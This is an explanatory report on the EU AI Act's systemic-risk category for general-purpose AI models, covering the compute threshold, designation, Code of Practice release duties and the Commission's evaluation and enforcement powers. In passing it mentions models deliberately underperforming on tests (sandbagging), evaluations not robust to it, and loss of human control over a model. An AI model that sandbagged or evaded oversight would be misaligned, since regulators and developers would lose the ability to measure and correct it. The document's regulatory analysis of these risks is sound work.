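# The EU AI Act's systemic-risk category for general-purpose AI models and its use to restrict releases

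## What the Act means by systemic risk and which models it covers

The EU AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and has begun to apply in stages since then. Most of its rules concern AI systems in particular uses, such as hiring or border control. A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI models, the large models on which chatbots, coding agents and many other products are built. The duties in that chapter fall on the provider, the company or body that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market. Providers based outside the EU have the same duties as those based inside it. Providers of a smaller group of these models, "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", must also evaluate their models, assess and reduce the large-scale dangers these models may pose, report serious incidents, and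 protect the models from theft.

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has had the power to enforce these rules. In serious cases it can request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's alert *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). People disagree about whether the Commission should wait until a model has hurt someone before taking such a step. Much of that disagreement depends on how the Act defines its terms, which models they cover, and who has to prove what.

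### The definition, phrase by phrase

The category depends mainly on two definitions in Article 3, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51* reproduces word for word. Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows "significant generality", can competently perform many distinct tasks, and can be built into many kinds of downstream product. The definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Because generality is hard to measure, the European Commission offers a working test in its published answers to common questions. A model normally counts if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. A floating-point operation is one step of computer arithmetic, such as a multiplication.

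Article 3(65) defines systemic risk in part as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. This standard is relative, so it rises whenever the leading models improve, and it does not mention danger. The Act's working assumption is that risk comes with capability. *Recital 111*, one of the explanatory notes that precede the articles, states that systemic risks "result from particularly high capabilities".

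The risk must also have "a significant impact on the Union market". A model's reach alone can produce that impact, so a model that a great many businesses and people depend on may qualify. The impact can also come from negative effects on people's health or safety, on public security, on fundamental rights or on society in general, as long as these effects are "actual or reasonably foreseeable".

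"Actual" effects are ones that have happened. "Reasonably foreseeable" effects have not happened, or not yet, but someone with the relevant knowledge could expect them. The Act joins the two with "or", so either is enough, and a systemic risk can exist before any harm has occurred. "Reasonably" presumably excludes dangers that nobody can connect to what the model is able to do, but the Act does not attach a probability to the word or say how much evidence makes a harm foreseeable. The phrase only helps define systemic risk, and separate articles govern what the Commission must show before it restricts a model.

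The definition ends by requiring that the effects "can be propagated at scale across the value chain". That chain runs from the model's developer, through the companies that build products on the model, to the people who use those products. A defect in one widely used model will turn up in every product that contains it. This is a large part of the reason for regulating the model as well as the products.

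The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of questions and answers from early 2025, describes systemic risks as risks of large-scale harm, such as a model that makes chemical or biological weapons easier to develop or an autonomous model that people fail to control. The Commission's 2026 press release, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, also lists radiological and nuclear incidents, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

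Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues that the Act builds the uncertainty about these models into the law rather than resolving it, and that systemic risk becomes a "flexible yet uncertain legal category". This seems right for the definition in Article 3(65), which uses "significant", "reasonably foreseeable" and "at scale" without giving numbers. It applies less well to the question of which models the category covers, because the Act does give a number for that.

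### How the category emerged in 2023

The systemic-risk category was a late addition to the Act. By 2023 the two bodies that pass EU laws had each added rules for general-purpose AI to the draft, but their rules differed. The Council, which represents the member states, wanted to regulate general-purpose systems that might end up in high-risk uses. The European Parliament wanted requirements on the underlying models, then usually called foundation models. The Council's presidency circulated a compromise text on 28 November, eight days before a decisive round of talks, in a note titled *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Council of the EU, 2023). The text proposed regulating the models, with light duties for all general-purpose models and heavier ones for those with systemic risk.

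That note already contains most of the present structure, including the definition of high-impact capabilities, but it differs from the final law in three details. The draft presumed high-impact capabilities above 10^26 operations, ten times the final threshold. It made reach a separate ground for classification, and presumed it for any model available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. It also defined systemic risk by the "potential to cause serious negative impact", while the final text refers to actual or reasonably foreseeable effects. This last change probably narrows the definition a little, because a potential impact can be too remote to be reasonably foreseeable.

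The draft also justified the category on the ground that the outputs of such a model "may not be known and understood" when its provider develops and releases it. So the drafters meant the category, at least in part, for cases where nobody yet knows what a model will do. Recital 111 retains a version of this reasoning, stating that people may understand a model's full range of capabilities better once it is on the market.

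### The compute presumption

The European Commission's *Article 51* page displays the version of the article of 27 July 2026. Under that version, a model falls into the category if either it has high-impact capabilities, judged with "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks", or the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

Under the capability route, the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if the total computation used to train it exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations. Recital 111 calls compute "one of the relevant approximations" for capability, and it is useful because a provider can estimate it before the model exists. Training at this scale requires reserving computing capacity well in advance, and the Commission expects providers to make an estimate before they begin a large pre-training run (the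 long first phase of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of data). In early 2025 the Commission estimated that training a model at the threshold would cost tens of millions of euros.

A common rule of thumb gives the estimate:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model. Tokens are the fragments of words, or of other data, that the model trains on. The 6 is the approximate number of arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter afterwards takes about four more.

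Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 3.6 × 10^25, floating-point operations. That is more than three times the threshold, so the presumption applies. It would not have applied under the 2023 draft, which set the threshold at 10^26. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on the same number of tokens takes about 6.3 × 10^24 operations, which is below the current threshold. With 15 trillion tokens, a model reaches the threshold at about 111 billion parameters.

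The rule of thumb covers only training on the main body of data, but the legal count is wider. Under Recital 111, it includes all computation meant to improve the model before deployment, such as fine-tuning and generating synthetic data (training material produced by another model). According to the Commission's answers, computation used to generate synthetic data counts unless the data are publicly accessible, but computation used to train the model that generated them does not.

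This can move a model over the threshold. Suppose that 5 of the smaller model's 15 trillion tokens were private synthetic text, written by the 400-billion-parameter model. Generating text needs only the prediction step, which takes about two operations per parameter per token, so producing those tokens took 2 × (4 × 10^11) × (5 × 10^12), or 4 × 10^24, operations. Added to the original 6.3 × 10^24, the total is 1.03 × 10^25, just over the threshold. Providers may choose how to make their estimates. An annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offers two methods. One starts from the model's architecture, as the rule of thumb does, and the other starts from the hardware and how long it ran.

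The Commission treats everything a provider develops from the same large pre-training run as a single model, whatever its name, so compute used in later rounds of training adds to that model's total. If a different company modifies the model, that company becomes the provider of the result only if the change is significant. As a rough test, a change is significant if it used more than a third of the original training compute. For the 400-billion-parameter model, that would be 1.2 × 10^25 operations, and few modifications today come close to that amount.

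A model trained with less than 10^25 floating-point operations could still qualify as having high-impact capabilities based on benchmark results. However, the Commission does not expect providers of such models to notify it or take on the extra duties unless it has designated the model. More direct methods of judging capability are in development. JRC (2025), from the Commission's in-house research service, describes a series of six expert reports on compute thresholds and ways to categorise models.

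Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to keep up with the state of the art. It can do this through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that does not require reopening the Act itself. The threshold was still 10^25 in the text of 27 July 2026, although the European Commission's fact page *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes it as "currently under review". An internal Commission note made the review a priority for 2026 and lowered the priority of work on the systemic-risk criteria, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that tens of models would probably exceed the threshold within months. There is a larger dispute over whether training compute identifies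 the right models at all.

### Designation by the Commission

A test based on training compute misses some important models. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier acknowledged this in 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model that it said it had trained cheaply. Pinsent Masons' *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review* quotes him as saying DeepSeek had shown that "frontier capabilities can also be reached with less compute".

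In such cases the Commission can designate a model by an individual decision, either on its own initiative or after a qualified alert, which is a formal, reasoned warning from the Scientific Panel of independent experts. Annex XIII of the Act sets out the criteria. The first criteria listed in Prighter's *Annex XIII* are the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the amount of training compute (or substitutes for it such as cost, time or energy) and the kinds of input and output the model handles. Recital 111 also mentions the number of business and end users, the model's autonomy, how easily it scales, and the tools it has access to. Reach was a separate ground in the 2023 draft but is now one consideration among several.

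The recital calls for an overall assessment, so no score on a single criterion determines whether a model is designated. The Commission has said, though, that autonomy or tool use can be decisive, so it would probably use designation to cover a fairly small model that works well as an agent. The 70-billion-parameter model from the example above, at 6.3 × 10^24 operations, falls below the threshold for the presumption, but the Commission could still designate it. None of the criteria requires that the model has harmed anyone.

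Designation can also be used when a provider fails to report a model that meets the capability test, or when nobody knew that the model met it. Under the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 113*, the Commission should have the power to designate such a model once it becomes aware of it.

### Notification, rebuttal and reassessment

Article 52 sets out the notification procedure, and the European Commission's *Article 52* page gives its text in the same consolidated version. A provider must notify the Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after its model meets the capability condition or after it becomes known that the model will meet it. Because providers plan their compute in advance, the duty can arise during training or before it starts. The notification must include the information that shows the condition is met.

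A provider may argue with its notification that its model should stay out of the category. Under Article 52(2), the arguments must be "sufficiently substantiated" and show that, because of its specific characteristics, the model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk. One way to do this is to rebut the presumption with evidence that the model is less capable than the most advanced models. A provider that used its 10^25 operations inefficiently might succeed with that argument. If the Commission is not convinced, it must reject the arguments, and the model stays classified.

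A provider generally cannot avoid the category by pointing to safeguards, such as the model's refusal to discuss pathogens or the monitoring of users for misuse. In the Commission's view, such measures may make a systemic risk acceptable but do not remove it, so classification depends on the risk the model would present without them. Contesting the classification does not delay the extra duties, which apply from the moment the model meets the condition. If the Commission accepts the provider's arguments, the duties cease only from the date of acceptance.

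When a model's training compute exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations, the provider must prove that the model does not pose systemic risk. The Commission does not have to identify a danger or describe how it might come about.

A provider whose model the Commission has designated can ask for reassessment. The request must give "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the decision. The provider must wait at least six months after the designation to ask, and at least another six if the Commission reassesses the model and keeps the designation. The Commission must take the request into account but may decline to reassess the model. Article 52(5) gives this right only to providers of designated models. For a model in the category because of its compute, the Commission says it may consider information that arrives after the notification, and that its decision may set out conditions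 for reconsidering the case.

### Who supervises, and whether the Commission has designated any model

The AI Office, a part of the Commission, supervises general-purpose models for the whole EU, whereas the rest of the Act leaves much of the oversight of AI systems to national authorities. The presidency argued in its 2023 note that rules for general-purpose models would need a more centralised system with close links to scientists. The Scientific Panel, which has 60 members, provides part of that link. It advises the AI Office and issues alerts, but it first met only shortly before enforcement began. The AI Office's technical staff is small for the job. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* (2026) counted 36 people in the unit that evaluates the most advanced models.

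The Commission does not appear to have designated any model with systemic risk by decision. Its press release of 31 July 2026 on the start of enforcement names none. Article 52(6) requires the Commission to ensure that a list of models with systemic risk is published and kept up to date, but no such list seems to have been published. The category may still include models, because a model that meets the capability condition belongs to it without any decision. Regnier said in 2025 that large numbers of models had probably already passed the compute threshold. Without a list or designation decisions, however, outsiders cannot check which models the Commission regards as covered.

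News reports of a "designation" can be confusing because the Digital Services Act (DSA), an EU law that regulates online services such as platforms and search engines, also uses the term. *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission designated ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under that law on 31 August 2026. The designation applies to ChatGPT as a service and does not decide the status of any OpenAI model under the AI Act.

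Classification, by whichever route, changes a provider's duties but does not restrict the model. A provider whose model passes 10^25 operations needs no licence to release it, and a designation decision does not take a model off the market. The power to restrict a model is separate, and the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes it as one the AI Office may use where its technical discussions with a provider have not been sufficient.

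Providers of general-purpose models, with or without systemic risk, have had to comply with their duties since 2 August 2025, but the AI Office's formal powers date from 2 August 2026. Until then, it could only receive information and hold discussions. Wilson Sonsini notes that the AI Omnibus, a 2026 amending law that postponed the Act's main rules for high-risk systems, did not change either date.

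Providers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Since the Commission counts every version from one pre-training run as the same model, this grace period can cover products that look new. For example, if a model released under a new name in late 2026 comes from a run whose first version went on the market in early 2025, its provider has until August 2027 to comply. Outsiders often cannot tell whether the grace period applies to a release, because that may depend on training details the provider has not made public.

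## How classification shapes a company's own decision to release

A provider decides for itself whether to release a model with systemic risk, since it needs no approval from the AI Office. Classification influences that decision by requiring the provider to look for large-scale dangers in the model and reduce them. A provider that has signed the EU's Code of Practice has also promised to hold the model back until it judges the remaining risk acceptable. Because the Commission's formal powers are so recent, the category has probably affected releases mainly through providers' own decisions so far.

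### The four duties of Article 55

Under the wording in RGPD's *Article 55*, the provider of a model with systemic risk has four duties on top of those that apply to every general-purpose model:

- It must evaluate the model with protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. This includes adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model do harmful things.
- It must assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, whether they come from the model's development, its release or its use.
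- It must keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, along with possible corrective measures.
- It must give the model and the physical infrastructure behind it adequate cybersecurity.

Article 55's duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks matters most to release decisions. It covers "possible" risks, so a provider cannot wait for an accident before acting, although people disagree about whether the duty applies before launch. The article does not specify how much risk is too much, or what a provider should do with a model it cannot make safe enough.

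The Code of Practice, drafted by independent experts and published on 10 July 2025, fills much of this gap. It is voluntary, but according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission and the AI Board (a body of member-state representatives) have confirmed that it is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. Its Safety and Security chapter, reproduced in full in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, applies only to models with systemic risk and contains ten commitments, each with detailed measures.

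An example helps to show how these measures affect a launch. Take the 400-billion-parameter model described above, which needs about 3.6 × 10^25 operations to train. Suppose that a company that has signed the Code settles on the training plan on Monday 4 January 2027 and hopes to launch on Monday 4 October. (The dates below ignore public holidays.)

### The framework comes first

On 4 January the company already knows that the model will pass the compute threshold, so it has until 18 January to notify the Commission. It also needs a Safety and Security Framework, a document that describes how it manages systemic risk across its models. It must confirm the Framework, which means obtaining its own internal approvals, within four weeks of the notification and at least two weeks before launch. If it notifies on 18 January, those deadlines are 15 February and 20 September, so it must confirm by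 15 February. The AI Office must have access to the unredacted Framework within five business days of confirmation, by 22 February at the latest.

In its Framework, the company has to state how it will decide whether a risk is acceptable and which safeguards it will need as its models become more capable. It must also estimate when its models will exceed the highest level of risk they have reached so far, and explain whether governments or other outsiders have any say in a decision to proceed. The company writes down these criteria about six months before it sees the main test results. It may change them later, but it has to record how and why, and the AI Office receives the new version. This makes it harder for the company to quietly relax its standards when a result is inconvenient.

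Missing the deadline for the Framework could delay the release, since a signatory may not launch within two weeks of confirming it.

The Code can also affect the model during training. A signatory has to run lighter tests at "trigger points" that it chooses in advance. Our company might test the model after 1.2 × 10^25 operations and again after 2.4 × 10^25. The rule on unacceptable risk applies to development as well as release, so if either result were bad enough, the company would have to stop training until it had dealt with the problem.

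### Finding and analysing the risks

Before launch the company must carry out a full assessment. It starts by compiling a list of risks that its model might pose in the areas that the Act's definition of systemic risk names. Whatever else is on the list, the company must always include four risks that the Code specifies:

- The model could help people carry out chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, or contribute to accidents of these kinds.
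- People could lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- The model could enable sophisticated cyberattacks on a large scale.
- The model could enable someone to manipulate the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of powerful decision-makers.

For each risk, the company develops scenarios of how the harm could happen. It then gathers general information from sources such as incident databases, expert interviews and studies of what competing models can do. It tests its own model, works out the steps that could lead to the harm in each scenario, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate can be a number, a range or a word such as "moderate".

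The Code is stricter about the tests. The company must make a serious effort, at least equal to that of the relevant misusers, to bring out everything the model can do. It must also minimise the chance that the model deliberately underperforms. Testers need suitable access, including, where appropriate, to the version with the fewest safeguards, because they can learn little about a model's knowledge of pathogens if safeguards block its answers. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most tests.

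Outside evaluators who do not depend on the company financially, operationally or through its management must also test the model. The company may skip this outside testing if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must have been on the market before the Code appeared or have gone through the full assessment, and the company must know it well and have no reason to think its risks unacceptable. The new model must not bring any materially different danger, and it must score no higher than the reference model on tests of general and dangerous capabilities, apart from minor increases that do not materially raise the risk. A company's most capable new model usually could not meet these conditions, though a small, cheap model could.

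The company may also proceed without outside evaluators if it searched early and found nobody qualified. The Code's example of an adequate search is a public call open for 20 business days. If it does proceed without them, the company must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

Suppose our company opens its call on 5 July, closes it on 30 July, and gives the evaluators from 9 August to 3 September to run their tests. This leaves a month before the planned launch. If it opened the call on 6 September instead, the tests would finish at the end of October and the launch would slip by about four weeks.

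### Deciding whether the risk is acceptable

For each of the four specified risks, the company must define measurable "systemic risk tiers", which are levels based mainly on what a model can do. At least one tier must be above the level the model has reached. For other risks, the company may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable. It must explain why its criteria keep each risk, and the overall risk, acceptable. It must also include a safety margin to account for problems such as weak tests, later improvements in the model, and people getting around safeguards.

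The Code does not set a maximum acceptable probability of harm. Suppose two companies each estimate a 0.5% chance per year that their model will contribute to an attack that kills 100 people. If one accepts a chance of up to 1% and the other only up to 0.1%, only the first may launch its model. Both could be following the Code, provided each could justify its limit.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company's public summary of its Framework under the Code, shows how much a signatory decides for itself. OpenAI defines systemic risk to include the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It places a model in the middle of three tiers for biological and chemical threats if the model gives novices meaningfully more help in creating known threats than the tools available in 2021. Another company might compare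 its model with today's free models, find a smaller difference, and place an equally capable model in a lower tier. OpenAI also says that, as a precaution, it has treated some models as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule out that they had.

OpenAI's summary sets no tiers for harmful manipulation and calls the company's approach to that risk "exploratory". This looks like a gap, because the Code requires tiers for all four specified risks. The full version sent to the AI Office may include them.

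In our example, the outside evaluators find in August that the model, with its safeguards off, can help a novice make a known pathogen. The company's Framework places such a model in a tier that requires a filter to block requests for this help. The evaluators then get around the filter within a few hours, so the company cannot conclude that the risk is acceptable.

Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may proceed only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. If they are not, or foreseeably soon will not be, it must keep the model off the market, restrict it, withdraw it or recall it, "as necessary". It must also add safeguards, then identify and analyse the risks again and decide again whether they are acceptable.

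The company could delay the launch. If it repairs the filter between 6 and 17 September and the evaluators need another four weeks, from 20 September to 15 October, it can launch on Monday 18 October at the earliest, two weeks late. The delay may be shorter, because the company does not have to repeat parts of the assessment that are still valid.

The company could also narrow the launch, for instance by limiting access to vetted users or by not publishing the model's parameters. The narrower release would still have to pass the same test. OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) describes a similar approach to cyber capabilities, a "Trusted Access" programme meant to help legitimate defenders while reducing misuse. If neither new safeguards nor narrower access makes the risk acceptable, the company has committed not to release the model at all.

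In this example, the company holds the model back because of a test result and a scenario, although nobody has made a pathogen. A signatory has therefore already agreed to restrict its own model on the basis of foreseen harm. A recital in the chapter expressly invokes the precautionary principle, which allows authorities to act before science has settled whether a serious risk is real. This does not mean the Commission could order the same restriction on the same evidence, because a company doesn't have to prove anything to withhold its own product.

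The Code is also meant to keep the people with the most to gain from a launch from judging its risk alone. Companies must assign responsibility for overseeing risk management, managing the risks, supporting and monitoring that work, and checking that it is adequate. One accepted arrangement includes an executive who monitors risk management and does not also run research or product development. The Code does not give this executive a veto over the launch. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) offers a detailed checklist for dividing these roles, on the ground that this part of the commitment most needs clarification.

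### The Model Report and the launch

The company presents its case for release in a Safety and Security Model Report. The company must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable and name the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. It must also explain how it reached its decision and whether the outside evaluators influenced that decision. The report must include the relevant test results, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, a comparison of the risks with and without safeguards, and an outline of how the company intends to develop the model further over the next six months.

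A signatory must create the Model Report before it places the model on the market, and give the AI Office access "by the time" it does so. For our company, that deadline is now 18 October. The Code lets the company give access up to 15 business days later, by 8 November, if the AI Office thinks the company is acting in good faith. In that case, the company must still provide an interim report without delay, covering its reasons for proceeding and any important changes in the wider risk landscape, such as a new training technique.

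The company can launch on 18 October without waiting for a reply, and the public could be using the model for three weeks before the AI Office sees the full report. If the AI Office did not accept that the company was acting in good faith, the full report would be due by launch, and a company that had not finished it would have to postpone. This gives the AI Office some influence over timing, but that influence is much weaker than a power to approve releases.

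The decision to release remains open to revision. If somebody found a new way around the repaired filter, the company would have to reassess the model and update the Model Report, and might have to restrict or withdraw the model. For its most capable models it must generally update the report at least every six months even if nothing has gone wrong. It also has to report serious incidents quickly, counting from the day it learns that its model was involved:

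| What the model led to, directly or indirectly | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's parameters | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

These deadlines also apply when the company has no proof but suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model caused the harm.

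### Who has signed, and what happens to those who have not

As of September 2026, the Commission's list of signatories had 21 companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Euronews (2025) reported about 26 initial signatories in August 2025. The reason for the lower number is unclear, though signatories may withdraw at any time. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would be subject to its duties, so many of the 21 probably have no model with systemic risk.

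xAI signed the Code's Safety and Security chapter but not its chapters on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign any of it. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said the Code created legal uncertainty and contained measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", as Euronews' *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025) reported. The Chinese developers Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot are also not among the signatories.

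A provider that refuses to sign the Code still has to meet its duties under the Act. *Article 55(2)* requires providers that follow neither an approved code nor a European harmonised standard to show "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. The European Commission's *General FAQ* suggests that they do this through a gap analysis, comparing their own measures with the Code's. It adds that they may receive more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office will know less about what they do. The Code is therefore likely to be a benchmark even for companies that reject it, although they have not promised to follow its rule against releasing a model with unacceptable risk.

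Meta is the clearest example. In October 2026 it released Muse Wonder, which it says matches ChatGPT and Claude at coding and professional work. Constantin (2026) wrote in *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* that Meta's duties under the Act depend on whether it publishes the model's parameters. This is true of some documentation duties, but the exemption for open models does not cover models with systemic risk, according to the Code's transparency chapter. If Muse Wonder falls in the category, Meta must meet all four Article 55 duties whether or not it publishes the parameters.

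One advantage of signing the Code is that the Commission says it will focus its enforcement for signatories on whether they adhere to it. But adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the Act, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, so a signatory could follow the Code and still face an investigation. Breaches of the Act can lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

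### Should companies judge their own models?

One objection is that the company that profits from a release also decides how much risk is acceptable. In an open letter summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), three AI policy organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, warn that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations. They ask the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about matters such as compute use and evaluation results.

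The main reply is that a company's judgement is not final, because the AI Office receives the criteria and the reasons for them and can conclude that they are inadequate. The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, with additional questions about Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Uuk reports that the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they changed their risk assessment and safety practices after recent incidents.

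The AI Office can judge fairly well from the documents it receives whether a company's criteria are lax, but it can only check for mistaken or misleading test results by testing the model itself. That requires staff. The experts who led the chapter's drafting recommended expanding the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people, while The Next Web counted 36 when enforcement began. Testing also takes time, and a company that sends its Model Report on launch day has no obligation to wait for the results.

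## What the Commission can order and what evidence each step requires

When the AI Office doubts a provider's judgement about its own model, it normally starts with technical discussions, which the European Commission calls its "first tool of choice". If these do not settle the matter, Articles 90 to 94 and 101 of the Act provide formal powers that range from a request for documents to a request to take a model off the EU market, with a fine for refusing. In July 2026 the Commission also adopted Implementing Regulation 2026/1755, whose procedural rules add a power to order urgent interim measures.

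| Step | Trigger in the words of the law | Must harm have occurred? |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified alert, Article 90 | "reason to suspect" a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level", or that the model meets the conditions for classification | No |
| Information request, Article 91 | information "necessary for the purpose of assessing compliance" | No |
| Evaluation to check compliance, Article 92(1)(a) | the information already gathered "is insufficient" | No |
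| Evaluation to study risk, Article 92(1)(b) | "to investigate systemic risks at Union level" | No |
| Structured dialogue, Articles 91 to 93 | none; the AI Office "may initiate" it | No |
| Binding commitments, Article 93(3) | the provider "offers commitments to implement mitigation measures" | No |
| Request to comply with Articles 53 and 54, Article 93(1)(a) | "necessary and appropriate" | No |
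| Request to reduce a risk, Article 93(1)(b) | "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk" after an evaluation | No |
| Request to restrict, withdraw or recall, Article 93(1)(c) | "necessary and appropriate" | No |
| Interim measure, Implementing Regulation, Article 5(3) | urgency, "a risk of serious damage" and a "prima facie finding of an infringement" | No |
| Fine, Article 101 | the provider "intentionally or negligently" committed a listed breach | No |
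| *For contrast:* serious incident, Article 3(49) | an incident that "directly or indirectly leads to" a listed harm | Yes |

The last row covers the provider's duty to report serious incidents. The Act's definition of a serious incident begins with an "incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" (DLA Piper, 2025). *Serious Incident (AI Definition)* lists the harms involved, such as death and serious damage to property. The Code's reporting deadlines above cover the same harms, plus cybersecurity breaches.

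Where the legislators wanted a rule to depend on harm, they listed the harms. They did not do this for the enforcement powers, which is good evidence that the Commission need not wait for harm to occur. But this difference in drafting does not settle how strong the evidence of future harm must be.

### From an alert to an evaluation

Under Article 90 of the AI Act, the Scientific Panel needs only "reason to suspect" a risk to send a qualified alert, but the risk must be "concrete" and "identifiable". This probably rules out an alert based on a general worry about advanced AI, because the panel has to name a danger and connect it to a particular model. The alert must set out the facts and the panel's reasons. The Commission may then use its other powers to investigate, after informing the AI Board, but it does not have to. It can also use those powers without an alert.

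The Commission can request documents without suspecting a breach. Article 91 of the AI Act allows it to request the documentation that providers keep under Articles 53 and 55, and any other information it needs to assess compliance. The request must give a deadline and state the fines for incorrect or misleading answers. A provider's lawyers may reply on its behalf, but the provider remains responsible for what the lawyers send.

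Testing the model is a bigger step, and the grounds for it depend on the model's classification. The European Commission's *Article 92* requires the AI Office to consult the Board before any evaluation. The Office can test for compliance only after finding the provider's information insufficient. For models in the systemic-risk category, it can also test to investigate systemic risks, without first requesting documents or suspecting a breach. The article mentions a qualified alert as the typical reason for such an investigation ("in particular") but does not require one.

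The company in the earlier example launched its 400-billion-parameter model on 18 October 2027 after repairing a filter meant to block requests about pathogens. If the AI Office doubts that the repair works, it can ask for the test records, or it can consult the Board and test the filter without first requesting the records.

### How deep the Commission's access goes

The Act lets the Commission request access to a model through APIs, which let software send it inputs and receive its outputs, or through other "appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". Under Article 2 of *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, access may include the model's weights (its trained parameters), the infrastructure that hosts it, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. This access may match or exceed that of the provider's own employees. The Commission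 may also require the provider to disable any logging that would track what the Commission's testers do.

Uuk (2026) argues in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* that testing through an API cannot identify some systemic risks. The paper, written for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks, cites METR's evaluation of OpenAI's o3 model as an example. METR, an independent testing organisation, warned that its set-up was "not robust to sandbagging", meaning that the model could have underperformed on purpose without the testers noticing.

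Trade associations objected to the depth of access when the Commission consulted on a draft in the spring of 2026. CCIA Europe (2026), which represents computer, communications and internet companies, called the access unlimited and disproportionate. It wanted the Commission to prefer APIs and to treat access to a model as a last resort. BSA (2026), which represents software companies including Microsoft and OpenAI, wanted the Commission to drop access to source code and to keep third parties away from the weights. Weights are a target for states and organised criminals because anyone who holds them can retrain the model for another purpose. BSA also noted that a provider may have no authority over the cloud companies that host its model, and might not host an open-weight model at all.

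Both associations opposed the rule on logging. CCIA Europe argued that it conflicts with the cybersecurity duty in Article 55, and BSA argued that a provider without logs cannot check whether the testers kept to the stated purpose. This objection seems stronger than the one about weights, because logs are a basic way to detect theft, whereas testers with only API access may be unable to find out what a model can do once somebody removes its safeguards. But as Uuk points out, a provider that can watch the tests could adapt the model's behaviour to them. BSA suggested that the two sides agree on a logging protocol, which might meet both concerns.

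The final text keeps every form of access that the associations opposed, but adds that access must be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation". It requires providers only to disable logging, while the draft quoted in PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026) referred to disabling and removing it. Providers can now raise concerns about an expert's independence, as CCIA Europe had asked, and experts must declare their interests, as Uuk had asked.

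Uuk also wanted the rules to cover versions of a model without safeguards. The final text does not mention these versions, but it forbids constraints that "materially impede an appropriate evaluation". A filter that stops testers from measuring a model's knowledge of pathogens would probably be such a constraint.

### Dialogue and binding commitments

The AI Office may open a structured dialogue before it requests information, access or measures. BSA asked the Commission to make the dialogue compulsory before a request for access, but the final rules leave it optional.

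Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the provider of a model with systemic risk may offer commitments to reduce a risk during a dialogue with the Commission about measures. The Commission can then make the commitments binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) compares this to EU competition law, where a company can end an investigation by changing its behaviour without the Commission finding that it broke the law.

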